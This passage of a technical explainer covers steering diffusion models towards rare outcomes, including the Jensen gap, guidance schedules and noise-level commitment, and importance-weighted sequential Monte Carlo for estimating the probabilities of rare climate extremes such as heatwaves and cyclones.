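| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Plug-in, one completion | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
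| Plug-in, eight completions | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped, one completion | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

With one completion, plug-in guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise, by slightly more than the margin of error. Damping raised the score, but by less than that margin. Picking the best of 16 images made the four methods nearly equal, so in this test the choice of starting noise mattered more than the guidance. Readable signs were already common without guidance, which favours best-of-n.

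### The Jensen gap

The excessive push within a mode and the missing push between modes have the same source, which is easiest to see in a value network. Training adjusts the network's output V(x_t) to minimise the average of (V(x_t) − λr(x₀))². At each x_t, the constant with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the targets, so a perfectly trained network gives

V(x_t) = E[λr(x₀) | x_t].

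Exact guidance needs log E[e^(λr(x₀)) | x_t] instead. The exponential function curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least the exponential of the average, and V is never larger than log h_t. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, identify this gap as a cause of infeasible plans. Expanding the logarithm for small λ gives its approximate size:

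log h_t − V ≈ ½λ² Var(r(x₀) | x_t).

To leading order, the value network leaves out a bonus for uncertainty about the reward. The sampler follows gradients, so the effect depends on the direction in which that uncertainty increases. In the parabola example, the reward varies more when the denoised estimate is far from 3. The missing term would have pulled samples away from 3, so guidance towards 3 is too strong without it. In the example with two modes, the uncertainty increases towards the rare mode, so guidance towards it is too weak.

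At x_t = 0, the value network's output is 6.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.007, while log h_t is 0.69. The network's push is 0.0045 instead of 0.324, about 72 times too weak. For a smooth reward, the average one-sample plug-in push is exactly the gradient of V, so it has the same error. For a step reward, the plug-in push is zero, while the value network's push is still 0.0045.

Lee and Choi also argue that the error grows with the dimension d, the number of entries in a plan. Their proposition is that for any non-constant reward, some noisy plan has a gap of at least c√d/√(1−α) between the exact and learned gradients, where 1−α is the variance of the added noise and c does not depend on d. In the proof, they write the gap as the length of E[δε]/√(1−α), where ε is the noise vector and δ is a number that measures how much e^r, divided by its mean, differs from r. A noise vector with d entries has a length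 of about √d, and they pick a noisy plan for which δ is correlated with ε.

That last step needs a condition that the proposition omits. In the proof's setting, the entries of ε are independent and have unit variance, so the length of E[δε] cannot exceed √E[δ²] in any dimension. The gap can therefore grow as √d only if the typical size of δ grows as well. A return that sums a separate reward for each entry meets this condition, since d errors of similar size c combine to a length of c√d, but a reward that depends on only one entry does not. The proposition is thus plausible for long plans with a reward at every step, but the correct push then also grows as √d, so the error need not become a larger fraction of it. Lee and Choi respond by projecting each guided sample back towards the training data instead of correcting the gradient.

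Training a network on e^(λr) instead of λr would remove the gap, because the mean of those targets is h_t. But with λ ≈ 6.9 in the two-mode example, 999 targets out of 1,000 would equal 1 and the other would equal 999, so the fit would depend on a handful of examples.

### Classifiers, higher scales and tokens

A classifier trained on noisy samples avoids the Jensen gap because its correct output is the label probability given x_t, and guidance uses the gradient of that probability's logarithm. But this gradient can be inaccurate even when the probability is accurate. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) show this in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* by adding fast, shallow ripples to a correct classifier. As the ripples become faster and shallower, the classifier's error approaches zero, while the mean squared error of its gradient can grow without limit.

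They also prove that smoothness prevents this. If the data are bounded, the classifier is as smooth as the true label probabilities, and its average KL divergence from them is ε², then the squared gradient error is at most of order dε, up to logarithmic factors. Halving that bound requires reducing the divergence to a quarter. The average is over noisy base samples, so points near a rare mode contribute little to it.

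Multiplying a classifier gradient by a constant at every noise level does not produce the tilted distribution, even when the gradient is exact. In the Gaussian example, suppose the label probability is proportional to e^(−(x₀−3)²). Doubling the gradient should give the tilt for λ = 2, which has mean 2.40 and variance 0.20, but a deterministic sampler gives mean 2.94 and variance 0.11. The correct push for λ = 2 has the divisor 1 + 4v, while doubling the push for λ = 1 leaves the divisor at 1 + 2v. The doubled push is therefore 5/3 times the correct strength at high noise and correct at the end of sampling, so no constant multiplier can fix it. Jiao and colleagues list it as an open question which distribution classifier-free guidance samples from when users raise its scale this way.

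Text and protein sequences consist of tokens, which cannot change by small amounts, so there is no gradient to follow. A discrete diffusion model replaces tokens at learned rates, and exact guidance multiplies the rate of each change from x to x′ by h_t(x′)/h_t(x). The same conditioning rule gives ∇log h_t in the continuous case. A protein with 100 positions and 20 possible amino acids has 1,900 single changes to evaluate at each step. A common shortcut estimates all the ratios from one gradient with respect to the tokens' numerical encoding, but this adds further error.

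### Why no efficient method works for every reward

Better approximations can't remove the difficulty entirely, because exact tilting is computationally hard in the worst case. Dandapanthula and Boffi attribute the NP-hardness results for quadratic rewards to two 2026 papers by Ankur Moitra, Andrej Risteski and Dhruv Rohatgi. Karan and colleagues cite 2024 proofs that sampling is intractable for some simple pairs of base model and reward.

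A simple reward can be hard to maximise, even when the base model is also simple. Suppose the base model produces d independent fair coin tosses, written as +1 and −1. Its score has a simple formula at every noise level. Now take any network of d nodes, assign one toss to each node, and let the reward be the number of links whose two ends have different values. A link between nodes i and j contributes (1 − x_i x_j)/2, so the reward is quadratic. Finding the assignment with the highest reward is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

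Every suboptimal assignment has a reward at least 1 below the best, so with λ = d its weight is smaller by a factor of at least e^d. There are only 2^d assignments, so all the suboptimal ones together weigh at most (2/e)^d times as much as a single best one, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ times as much for 50 nodes. Nearly every sample from the tilted distribution would therefore solve the problem, so an efficient exact sampler would solve maximum cut efficiently.

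The argument concerns the hardest networks and a large λ. It rules out a general guarantee, even for methods that correct an approximate guidance gradient by weighting and resampling a modest number of particles. If finding any example of a behaviour is a hard search problem, guidance cannot avoid that search. Specific cases can still be easy, such as a Gaussian with a quadratic reward, which has a closed formula.

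### Learning the conditioning function

Guo and colleagues impose the hard constraint that every sample must lie in a set S, so h_t is the probability of ending in S. To estimate it, they run the base model many times and label each trajectory 1 if it ended in S and 0 if it did not. They then train a network with squared error to predict the label from the trajectory's intermediate points. The mean label given an intermediate point is h_t itself, so there is no Jensen gap.

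The gradient is again the weak point, so they propose a second network to learn it directly. Over a short step from x to x′ with noise variance Δ, the change in h_t is roughly ∇h_t·(x′ − x). Multiplying this change by x′ − x and dividing by Δ gives ∇h_t on average. The second network learns that average, and dividing its output by the first network's output gives the push. Both networks train only on unguided trajectories, so their training data does not change as the guidance improves.

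In theory, rarer events amplify the base model's errors more. For an event with probability at least ρ, Guo and colleagues bound the error that the base model contributes to the conditional distribution by 3/(2ρ) times the base model's total variation distance from the data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the data assign to any event. At ρ = 0.001, the factor is 1,500. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if the base model's distance from the data is below 1/1,500.

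They also bound the error in a distance that measures how far samples have to move, and point out that this second bound has no factor of 1/ρ. But it assumes that the data is log-concave, which excludes separate modes, and that the average of h_t^(−3/2) along conditioned trajectories is bounded by a finite constant. At the start of sampling h_t is close to ρ, so for ρ = 0.001 this constant has to be at least about 30,000. The bound therefore still depends on rarity through the constant.

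The events in the experiments are not very rare. In the first, samples from N(1, 4) must exceed 3, which has a probability of 16%. The largest difference between the generated and correct cumulative distributions was 0.069 with one network and 0.044 with two. In the second, both coordinates of a two-dimensional Gaussian must exceed 1, which has a probability of 9.5%. Learning the gradient directly with a second network cut the distance to the correct distribution from 0.345 to 0.077.

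A financial test used 64-day windows of returns for Apple, Amazon, Tesla and JPMorgan. The event was a fall of more than 5% in Tesla's cumulative log return over the last ten days. In base samples that met this condition, an equally weighted portfolio returned an average of −0.0221 over the last five days. With guidance at its theoretical strength, the average was −0.0001 for the one-network version and −0.0036 for the two-network version. Guo and colleagues therefore raised the guidance scale to 5 for the first and 2 for the second, which brought the averages to −0.0134 and −0.0113.

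On later market data, where 203 windows from 600 trading days met the condition, real returns averaged −0.0207, while the two sets of guided samples averaged −0.0112 and −0.0088. The tails matched better, with the worst 5% of returns beginning at −0.0859 in the real data and at −0.0939 and −0.0847 in the guided samples. A stress test using these samples would get extreme losses roughly right but understate the typical loss by about half.

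The guided model did not always satisfy the constraint either. When it had to produce waiting times above 1 from an exponential distribution with mean 1, about 9% of samples were below 1. Guo and colleagues describe this soft constraint as more realistic for simulations, but it lacks the guarantee that motivated the method. In a hospital simulation, they used a scale of about 12 to produce shorter gaps between arrivals and longer treatments. Queues grew without limit, as they did under the exact constraint, but more slowly.

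The networks learn from ordinary trajectories, but the guided sampler needs accurate gradients on the trajectories that lead to the target event. Guo and colleagues conjecture that this difference does not matter because a flexible enough network will be accurate at every point. These experiments barely test that assumption, and a much rarer event would test it better.

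## The noise level at which a trajectory can be turned

Even an accurate guidance gradient achieves little if it acts at the wrong noise level. The reverse process settles the coarse features of a sample while the noise is high and fills in the details as the noise falls. Later noise erases a push towards another mode that comes too early, and if the push comes too late, the score returns the sample to the mode it has already settled in. The useful range depends on the feature. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one guided step between σ = 20 and σ = 15 was enough to produce a tropical cyclone in a climate model that forms the seasonal signal near σ = 200.

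### When a trajectory commits

A trajectory has committed to a mode once almost all of its possible continuations end there. Bozorgnia (2026), in *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem*, analyzes the case of an exact score and a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. In this case, the chance of ending in a mode equals the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the current noisy sample came from that mode. If that chance is 99%, the mode stays the most probable one for the rest of the run with a probability of at least 98%.

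The theory comes from statistical physics. In 2023, Raya and Ambrogioni linked commitment to spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which a system with two equally good states falls into one of them. Biroli and colleagues studied the transition, which they called speciation. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how this line of work divides the reverse process into three regimes. The sample first wanders almost at random, then commits to one of the main classes, and finally may collapse onto a single training example.

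According to both *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* and *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, as the noise falls, a new peak in the noisy density normally appears on its own, away from the existing one. This newer work treats the symmetric picture, in which one peak splits into two equal ones, as the exception. With unequal modes, the original peak becomes the larger mode and the smaller mode appears later. As *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) points out, "speciation time" can therefore mean either the time when a trajectory commits or the time when new peaks emerge in the density.

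*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) measured commitment in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Khilar paused the generation of 320 images at 12 noise levels and restarted it 12 times from each level. Khilar treated an image as decided once no more than one restart in 12 ended differently from the original run, both at the current noise level and at all lower ones. The choice between vehicle and animal became fixed at about twice the noise level at which the choice of which animal did.

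Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, explain why the window closes on both sides. They track how fast uncertainty about the class disappears during sampling. For samples from class A, the contribution of a rival class B is proportional to the average of

(probability of B given the noisy sample) × |score for A − score for B|².

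The product is large only at intermediate noise levels. At high noise, B is still possible but the two scores barely differ, and by the time they differ strongly, at low noise, B has almost no probability left. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a model trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the product peaked at the noise levels where class-specific features emerged.

### How far a push has to go

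The two-mode example, with its common mode at −3 and its rare mode at 3, shows how the length of the push depends on the noise. The figures below are an original calculation, not published results. After noising, both modes are Gaussian with variance v = 0.25 + σ². At a point x, the log odds of the rare mode are 6x/v − L, where L = ln 999 ≈ 6.9 accounts for its rarity. The odds are even at x = Lv/6. In standard deviations, the distance from the common mode's centre to this boundary is

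3/√v + L√v/6.

The first term grows as the noise falls, because the gap between the modes grows relative to the noise. The second term grows with the noise, because a noisier sample gives less evidence of which mode it came from and has to lie further out to outweigh the rare mode's low starting odds. The sum is smallest at σ ≈ 1.5, where it equals √(2L) ≈ 3.7.

| σ | Distance to even odds (standard deviations) | Chance of the rare mode after a push of 3.7 standard deviations | Distance to the boundary in a deterministic sampler |
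|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8 | 0.8% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 4% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.7 | 50% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 20% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.001% | 5.0 |

Rarer modes need a larger push. For a mode with a probability of one in a million, the smallest push that works is 5.3 standard deviations, at σ ≈ 1.0. The distance between the modes does not change the size of the smallest push, but it does change the noise level at which that push works. Modes ten times as far apart would be easiest to switch between at σ ≈ 16, so coarse features have to be steered earlier than details.

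Exact guidance acts over many steps, but mostly in the same range. Conditioning on the rare mode requires 6.9 nats, of which about 1.9 fall above σ = 3, another 4.8 between σ = 3 and σ = 1, and only 0.2 below σ = 1. The rare mode first appears as a separate peak at σ ≈ 1.2, so guidance that started only then would miss part of this range. If the two modes were equally common, the density would split at σ ≈ 3.0.

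The table's last column shows that an early push still affects the outcome in a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise to erase it. In one dimension, such a sampler keeps trajectories in order, so the top 0.1% of points at any noise level end in the rare mode. Bozorgnia proves more generally that the region from which a deterministic sampler reaches a mode always has exactly that mode's probability. This makes it possible to steer by choosing the starting noise, but it also means that an early push in the wrong direction can persist to the end.

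### How strong guidance suppresses weak modes

Classifier-free guidance often causes this kind of early mistake. Its scale is λ, and λ = 1 means plain conditional sampling. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyses the case where the samples that fit a label form several modes of unequal size.

At high noise, the conditional score reflects only the average of these modes, which lies closer to the larger ones. Strong guidance carries trajectories towards λ times that average. When the modes separate, trajectories within a certain region still reach the weaker one. The size of λ does not affect this region, but few trajectories are now inside it. At low noise, guidance pulls the samples within each mode closer together, which removes variation in the details.

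*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the guided distribution for a simplified model, in which the conditional distribution is a mixture of Gaussians at equal distances from a centre and the unconditional distribution is a single Gaussian at that centre. Guidance moves the modes to λ times their original distance from the centre. It also gives extra weight to samples near the one that the sampler produces from a starting noise of exactly zero. The paper proves that this concentration has a limit, however large λ becomes.

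They tested the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, with prompts whose images split almost evenly between two modes, such as a subject facing left or right. Across 512 starting noises, the mode containing the zero-noise image became more common as λ rose, but some diversity remained even when λ was high.

That limit does not protect a weak mode. In one dimension, guidance in their model acts as if the starting noise should have been √λ times wider than it is, so too few trajectories start far enough out to reach a small mode. Extending their formula to two well-separated modes of unequal size, a mode with share π < ½ ends up with

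Φ(√λ Φ⁻¹(π)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A mode with a 45% share keeps 33% even at λ = 12, much like the FLUX result. A mode with a 10% share falls to 0.5% at λ = 4, and one with a 0.1% share practically vanishes. A label that covers both common and rare versions of a behaviour is therefore a poor tool for finding the rare ones. The label, or the reward, has to single out the rare mode itself.

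Researchers disagree about whether these distortions survive in high dimensions. Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, show that the overshoot and the loss of variance disappear in sufficiently high dimensions, so that guidance reproduces the conditional distribution. Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models*, find that the distortion remains if the number of classes grows exponentially with the dimension, and suggest that text-to-image models may approach this condition. They also generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and diversity fell as the guidance scale rose. It would be unwise to rely on high dimension to prevent these distortions when steering towards rare behaviours.

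### Constant, rising, falling and interval schedules

In *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, Jiang and Ma (2026) express the guided distribution as the conditional one multiplied by a correction that builds up along each trajectory. The contribution at each moment is proportional to λ − 1 times the rate at which the model adds noise in training. That rate varies about a hundredfold in standard models, so constant guidance acts mostly at high noise. Their schedule divides by the rate and also reduces guidance at both ends. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, it gave a better balance of diversity and fidelity than strong constant guidance.

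The simplest alternative is to apply guidance only within an interval of noise levels. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) first showed the benefit in a one-dimensional example with exact scores. With λ = 6 throughout, the sampler lost almost all of one of the two conditional modes, and turning guidance off at high noise restored it.

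They then tested large image models using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. For the largest model, the best constant scale gave an FID of 1.81. Guiding only 6 of the 32 steps, between σ = 1.61 and σ = 0.19, lowered the FID to 1.40 and allowed a scale of 2.0 instead of 1.2. The gain came mainly from covering more of the variety in the real images, and the quality of individual generated images changed little.

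Jin and colleagues compared rising and falling guidance schedules. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance at high noise gave similar layouts with large windows and cool colours, whether or not the scale fell later. Guidance that started weak and finished strong gave more varied rooms. But when they added small disturbances halfway through sampling, the resulting images differed only a quarter as much with a high late scale as with a low constant scale.

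They therefore proposed a guidance scale that rises and then falls, and compared it with an interval and with a smooth, beta-shaped curve that is also low at both ends. The table gives their results at a nominal scale of 9. Higher values are better for ImageReward and diversity.

| Schedule | FID, 10 network evaluations | ImageReward, 10 evaluations | Diversity, 10 evaluations | Diversity, 20 evaluations |
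|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 39.0 | 0.22 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Interval | 28.4 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Linear rise and fall | 30.3 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Beta-shaped | 32.2 | 0.79 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

No schedule is best on every measure. Interval guidance loses its diversity advantage at 20 evaluations, so part of the harm from constant guidance at 10 evaluations comes from the coarse steps. At a guidance scale of 3, interval guidance was less diverse than constant guidance (1.01 against 1.07). It can also weaken the prompt's effect. In *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025), two of four images made with interval guidance for a prompt about a zebra and a bed had no bed.

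Ventura and colleagues seem to contradict Jin and colleagues by recommending a falling schedule instead. In their theory, any schedule that keeps λ above 1 shrinks the variance within a class. They propose starting λ high and ending below 1, where guidance is weaker than plain conditional sampling and the samples can spread out again. But each class in their model is a single Gaussian, so strong early guidance has no weaker mode to suppress, and the theory doesn't justify guiding strongly at high noise when a label covers several modes. They have not yet tested the schedule on trained networks.

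All these schedules are designed to preserve the modes that conditional sampling would produce. Making a rare mode common instead requires guidance towards it while trajectories are committing to a mode. If guidance begins only after they have committed, the rare mode stays as rare as it was. Damping a reward at high noise also produces a rising schedule, but its purpose is to correct the size of the guidance.

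### Finding the window

No formula gives the right interval for a new behaviour. Even for one model and one set of images, the best interval depends on the measure of success. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed FID with features from a different network, DINOv2, the best interval for their largest model changed from 0.19–1.61 to 0.60–5.00. To search for an interval, they set the lower limit to zero, find the best upper limit, and then raise the lower limit, which matters less. Testing one step at a time did not work because it consistently underestimated the harm that builds up over consecutive steps.

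A rare behaviour is harder to tune for, because it barely affects average image quality. Restarting ordinary trajectories, as Khilar did, would not help, since 12 restarts would almost never show a mode with a probability of 0.1%. A user who has one example of the behaviour can add noise to it, denoise it many times and count how often the behaviour returns. Researchers have run such tests on images and found that the class changes abruptly beyond some noise level, while low-level features vary smoothly.

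In the two-mode example, a noised rare sample returns to its mode 91% of the time from σ = 1, about half the time from σ = 1.5 and 3% of the time from σ = 3. The push is shortest at exactly the noise level where the return rate is 50%. Real modes differ in shape, so this level is only a starting point for a search. The test also requires a sample of the rare behaviour, so it cannot help with a behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

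The measurement has to use the same network and sampler as the guided runs. Khilar found that an older model committed about 20% too late compared with its training data, and that a coarse 256-step sampler roughly doubled the class imbalance of a newer model. Individual samples also differ. *MAMBO-G* (2025) split 20 starting noises for each of 100 prompts into two halves by a ratio computed at the first step. The high-ratio half gave clearly worse images at the same guidance scale, but a schedule based only on the noise level would apply the same guidance to both halves.

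Even a well-timed push can move the sample to a region where the learned score is unreliable. In the two-mode example, only 0.06% of the noisy training data lie beyond the point where the shortest push ends.

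## Weighting and resampling guided samples

Approximate guidance produces rare samples in the wrong proportions. Importance sampling can correct this if the sampler records how much each guidance step favoured the outcome. Each guided sample gets an importance weight, equal to its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the guided sampler. Weighted averages of the samples then estimate averages under the base model. If the weights are correct, a poor guidance gradient makes these estimates noisier but does not bias them.

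### The weight of a trajectory

A diffusion model does not output the density of a finished sample, so the ratio is hard to compute from the sample alone. It is easy to compute for one step, because each step is a Gaussian draw. With a push g, the sampler moves from x to

x′ = x + Δ(s + g) + √Δ·z.

The base model would have reached the same x′ if its noise draw had been z + √Δ·g instead of z. Comparing the Gaussian densities of these two draws gives

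log(base probability / guided probability) = −½Δ|g|² − √Δ g·z.

The first term lowers the weight more for larger pushes. The second lowers it further if the noise happened to point the same way as the push, because the base model was then even less likely to arrive there. Adding these terms over all steps gives the log weight of the trajectory. The sampler already has g and z, so the weights need no extra network evaluations. Subedi and colleagues show that for other samplers that add Gaussian noise once per step, only the constants in the formula change.

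The probability of an event can be estimated by averaging the weights of the guided trajectories, counting zero for those that end outside the event. This estimate is unbiased whatever guidance is used. If the guidance were exact and the starting noise came from the right distribution, every trajectory would have the same weight, equal to the event's probability, so a single trajectory would be enough. Subedi and colleagues point out that this is circular, because constructing that starting distribution requires knowing the event's probability.

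A one-step example shows how much harm a bad push can do. Let the base model be N(0, 1) and the event be x > 3, which has probability 0.00135.

| Push | Samples inside the event | Relative error with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 86% |
| 3 | 50% | 6% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 52% |

With a push of 6, nearly every sample is a hit, but the estimate is almost as poor as with no guidance. Most of the event's probability under the base model lies just above 3, where the guided sampler rarely produces samples. The few samples there have weights near 1, while a typical sample near 6 has a weight of about 10⁻⁸. The share of samples that show the behaviour is therefore a poor measure of how well guidance works for estimating probabilities.

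### Resampling along the way

A trajectory of several hundred steps multiplies several hundred ratios, so the weights can spread over many orders of magnitude. The effective sample size measures the damage:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal, and 1 when one sample has all the weight. Four samples with weights 7, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 1.9.

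Sequential Monte Carlo limits the spread of the weights by stopping unpromising trajectories early and copying promising ones. Let r_σ be an estimate of the final reward for a sample at noise level σ. It is 0 at the start of sampling and equals the true reward at the end. Guidance pushes each sample along the gradient of r_σ.

1. Draw N starting noises, called particles, and give each a weight of 1.
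2. Move every particle by one guided step.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the ratio of base to guided step probabilities and by e^(r_new(x′) − r_old(x)), the growth in its guessed reward.
4. If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, such as N/2, draw N particles from the batch with probabilities proportional to their weights. Some particles then appear several times and others disappear. Give all of them the old average weight.
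5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The full update to the log weight is

r_new(x′) − r_old(x) − ½Δ|∇r_old(x)|² − √Δ ∇r_old(x)·z.

Along any trajectory, the guessed rewards cancel in pairs, leaving only the true reward of the finished sample. A bad guess therefore wastes particles on trajectories that end with low reward, but it does not shift the average. Keeping the average weight in step 4 preserves the running total used later to calculate the probability. The copies start out identical, but fresh noise in later steps makes them differ.

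Several methods use this scheme, including the twisted diffusion sampler, which Luhuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses approximate guidance to propose each step and becomes exact as the number of particles grows. "Twisting" means multiplying a step's probability by an estimate of the future reward, which approximates Doob's h-transform.

*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025), by Marta Skreta and colleagues, derives the weights in continuous time. The user specifies the density that the particles should follow at each noise level, such as p_σ e^(r_σ), and the weights make up the difference between that density and the one that the guided motion produces. Xie, Winkler and colleagues (2026) apply these correctors to molecules in *Enhanced Diffusion Sampling*, and the robot method of Yu and colleagues uses them as well. In the version for molecules, each particle receives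 half the gradient of r_σ. Over a short step, its log weight changes by

(growth in r_σ at a fixed point) + ½Δ ∇r_σ·∇log p_σ,

minus the average of this expression. A particle therefore gains weight where the score already pulls towards higher reward. This expression is exact only for infinitely small steps, whereas the earlier one is exact for the steps that the sampler actually takes.

### A smoothed threshold

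The method of Subedi and colleagues, DireSMC, applies sequential Monte Carlo to events of the form φ(x) ≥ τ, where φ is a measurement such as the average temperature of a region. Since a step reward has no useful gradient, they smooth it:

r(x) = ln Φ((φ(x) − τ)/δ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and δ is a smoothing width. The factor e^r is at least ½ inside the event and falls smoothly towards zero below the threshold, so samples outside the event still feel a push towards it. At the end, the method divides each weight by e^r and discards samples below τ, which removes the effect of the smoothing from the average.

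At higher noise levels, the ideal r_σ is the log h_t of exact guidance. DireSMC approximates it by treating the possible clean samples as a Gaussian centred on the denoised estimate m. For a linear measurement the result has a closed form:

r_σ(x_t) = λ_σ ln Φ((φ(m) − τ)/√(δ² + v)),

where v is the variance of φ under that Gaussian. The guidance scale λ_σ starts at zero, because m carries little information at high noise, and ends at 1.

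Including v makes a large difference when the rare mode is far away. In the earlier example, the unsmoothed reward gave no push halfway between the modes. Conditioning on the rare mode requires a push of 0.65 there at σ = 3. With a very small δ and λ_σ = 1, the formula above gives about 0.33, half the required push, and the weights can correct for the rest.

Subedi and colleagues prove that the resulting probability estimate is unbiased for any reward, any number of particles and any resampling rule. Unbiased means correct on average over repeated runs, so a single run can still be far off. Without resampling, the squared relative error is

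χ²/N, where χ² = E[(ideal path probability / guided path probability)²] − 1,

and the average is over guided trajectories. The ideal paths are those of the base model conditioned on the event. With no guidance χ² equals (1 − p)/p, which gives the usual cost of waiting for an event of probability p. With exact guidance, all that remains is the mismatch in starting noise. Rarity therefore affects the error only through the quality of the steering, although rarer events usually leave more room to steer badly. The effective sample size of the full path weights, as a fraction of N, approaches 1/(1 + χ²), so a user can monitor the steering without knowing the answer.

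Subedi and colleagues show that reweighting only the final guided samples by e^(−r), without recording path weights, fails even with perfect samples from the tilted distribution. The weights need a normalising constant, and estimating it from tilted samples requires examples of the common outcomes that the tilt was designed to avoid. For an event with a probability of 0.0069, 25,000 perfect tilted samples gave an estimate of 0.198, about 29 times too high. With the exact constant, 100 samples gave an estimate within 1% of the right answer. DireSMC accumulates the constant during sampling instead of estimating it from the final samples.

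The first test of the full method used a two-dimensional mixture of seven Gaussians with a known answer. The rare event was a first coordinate above 7, 8, 9 or 10, with probabilities from 6.9 × 10⁻³ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Two of the modes lean in opposite directions, so the rare region has two branches, and a sampler that finds only one would be wrong. With 1,000 particles and 1,000 steps, the estimates matched the reference and the samples covered both branches. The relative spread between runs stayed about the same at all four thresholds.

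### Hot, dry Julys in the Pacific Northwest

The larger test used a climate emulator, a diffusion model trained on the output of a physics-based climate model. The event was an extremely hot and extremely dry July, with conditions averaged over a box around the area of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, in a world 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Subedi and colleagues repeated the guided run 16 times, using 1,024 particles and 200 steps each time. The reference probabilities come from the large pool of unguided samples mentioned earlier, which took roughly 370 hours to generate on a graphics processor.

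| Reference probability | Estimate / reference | Relative spread between runs | Net speed-up (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 7% | 9× (3.5–22) |
| 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 11% | 47× (25–83) |
| 1.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413× (854–2,551) |

The speed-up compares the computation each method needs to reach the same spread. For the rarest event, ordinary sampling would need about 11 million draws, while the guided run needs 1,024 particles that each take 7.7 times as much computation. All the estimates are within about 4% of the reference, but for the rarest event the reference's own sampling error is about twice that, so the test cannot confirm such close agreement.

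Extreme heat and dryness occur together far more often than they would if they were independent. At the rarest level, each extreme has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so independent extremes would coincide with a probability of 10⁻⁸. The emulator's joint probability is about 1,400 times higher. The reward had to reflect this dependence, because multiplying separate rewards for heat and dryness pushed too few particles into the region where both occur, and the spread between runs rose from 8% to 31%.

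Resampling accounted for much of the gain. With weights alone, the spread for the rarest joint event was 27% and the speed-up was 126-fold. Extra random moves to separate copied particles did not help consistently, so the reported results omit them.

The method can still fail in individual runs. In one of the 16 runs for a dry July with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the descendants of a single particle accounted for most of the hits, and the estimate was 72% too high. That run alone raised the spread from 12% to 22%. The accuracy also depends on the settings. Halving the smoothing width used during most of the sampling raised the spread for the most common dry event from 7% to 43%, and the average of 16 runs fell to 78% of the reference. Unbiased methods with very uneven weights typically produce such underestimates, because most runs miss the rare, heavily weighted samples that would raise the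 average.

The same settings also worked across a range of global temperatures. For a fixed July temperature anomaly of 5.81 °C in the region, the estimated probability rose from about 10⁻⁶ without global warming to 95% at 4 °C of warming. Subedi and colleagues could check the estimates only from 1.5 °C upwards, because reference runs at lower levels of warming required too much computation. Guidance is worth the extra computation only when the event is rare enough. At 3 °C of warming, where the event has a probability of 39%, ordinary sampling was more accurate for the same computing time.

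### Weighting finished cyclones

Manshausen and colleagues used a different kind of weight for a similar problem. Their model, Climate in a Bottle, generates global weather states at a resolution of about 100 km from the sea surface temperature, date and time of day. They used a classifier trained on noisy weather states to guide the model towards a tropical cyclone at Miami.

Manshausen and colleagues use a deterministic sampler. It has no random steps whose probabilities they could compare, so they calculate the density of the finished sample. The sampler moves each point smoothly from noise to data, and the density around the point changes only as the flow spreads or squeezes the region around it. Running a finished sample back to noise and adding up this change gives its log density. They do this once with the base model's flow and once with the guided flow. The ratio of the two densities,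 which they call the odds ratio, is the importance weight.

The weights can in theory be calculated for any guidance, but in practice the calculation was fragile. With guidance at full strength, almost every sample contained a cyclone, but the odds ratios varied wildly. Some implied that a cyclone generated with guidance was far more likely to occur without it, which should seldom happen. Reducing guidance to a tenth of full strength brought the guided and base distributions closer together and made the weights usable.

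The noise levels at which guidance was applied mattered just as much. In a test with 704 samples, unguided sampling gave an estimated cyclone frequency of 1.7%. Weak guidance applied only between σ = 20 and σ = 15 gave 2.0%. Guidance of the same strength at all noise levels gave an impossible 133%, with a single sample dominating the sum. When guidance at all noise levels was weakened until it produced about as many cyclones as the restricted guidance, the estimate was 0.1%. Manshausen and colleagues suspect that guidance at low noise, where the classifier is sensitive to tiny changes, destabilises the run back to noise.

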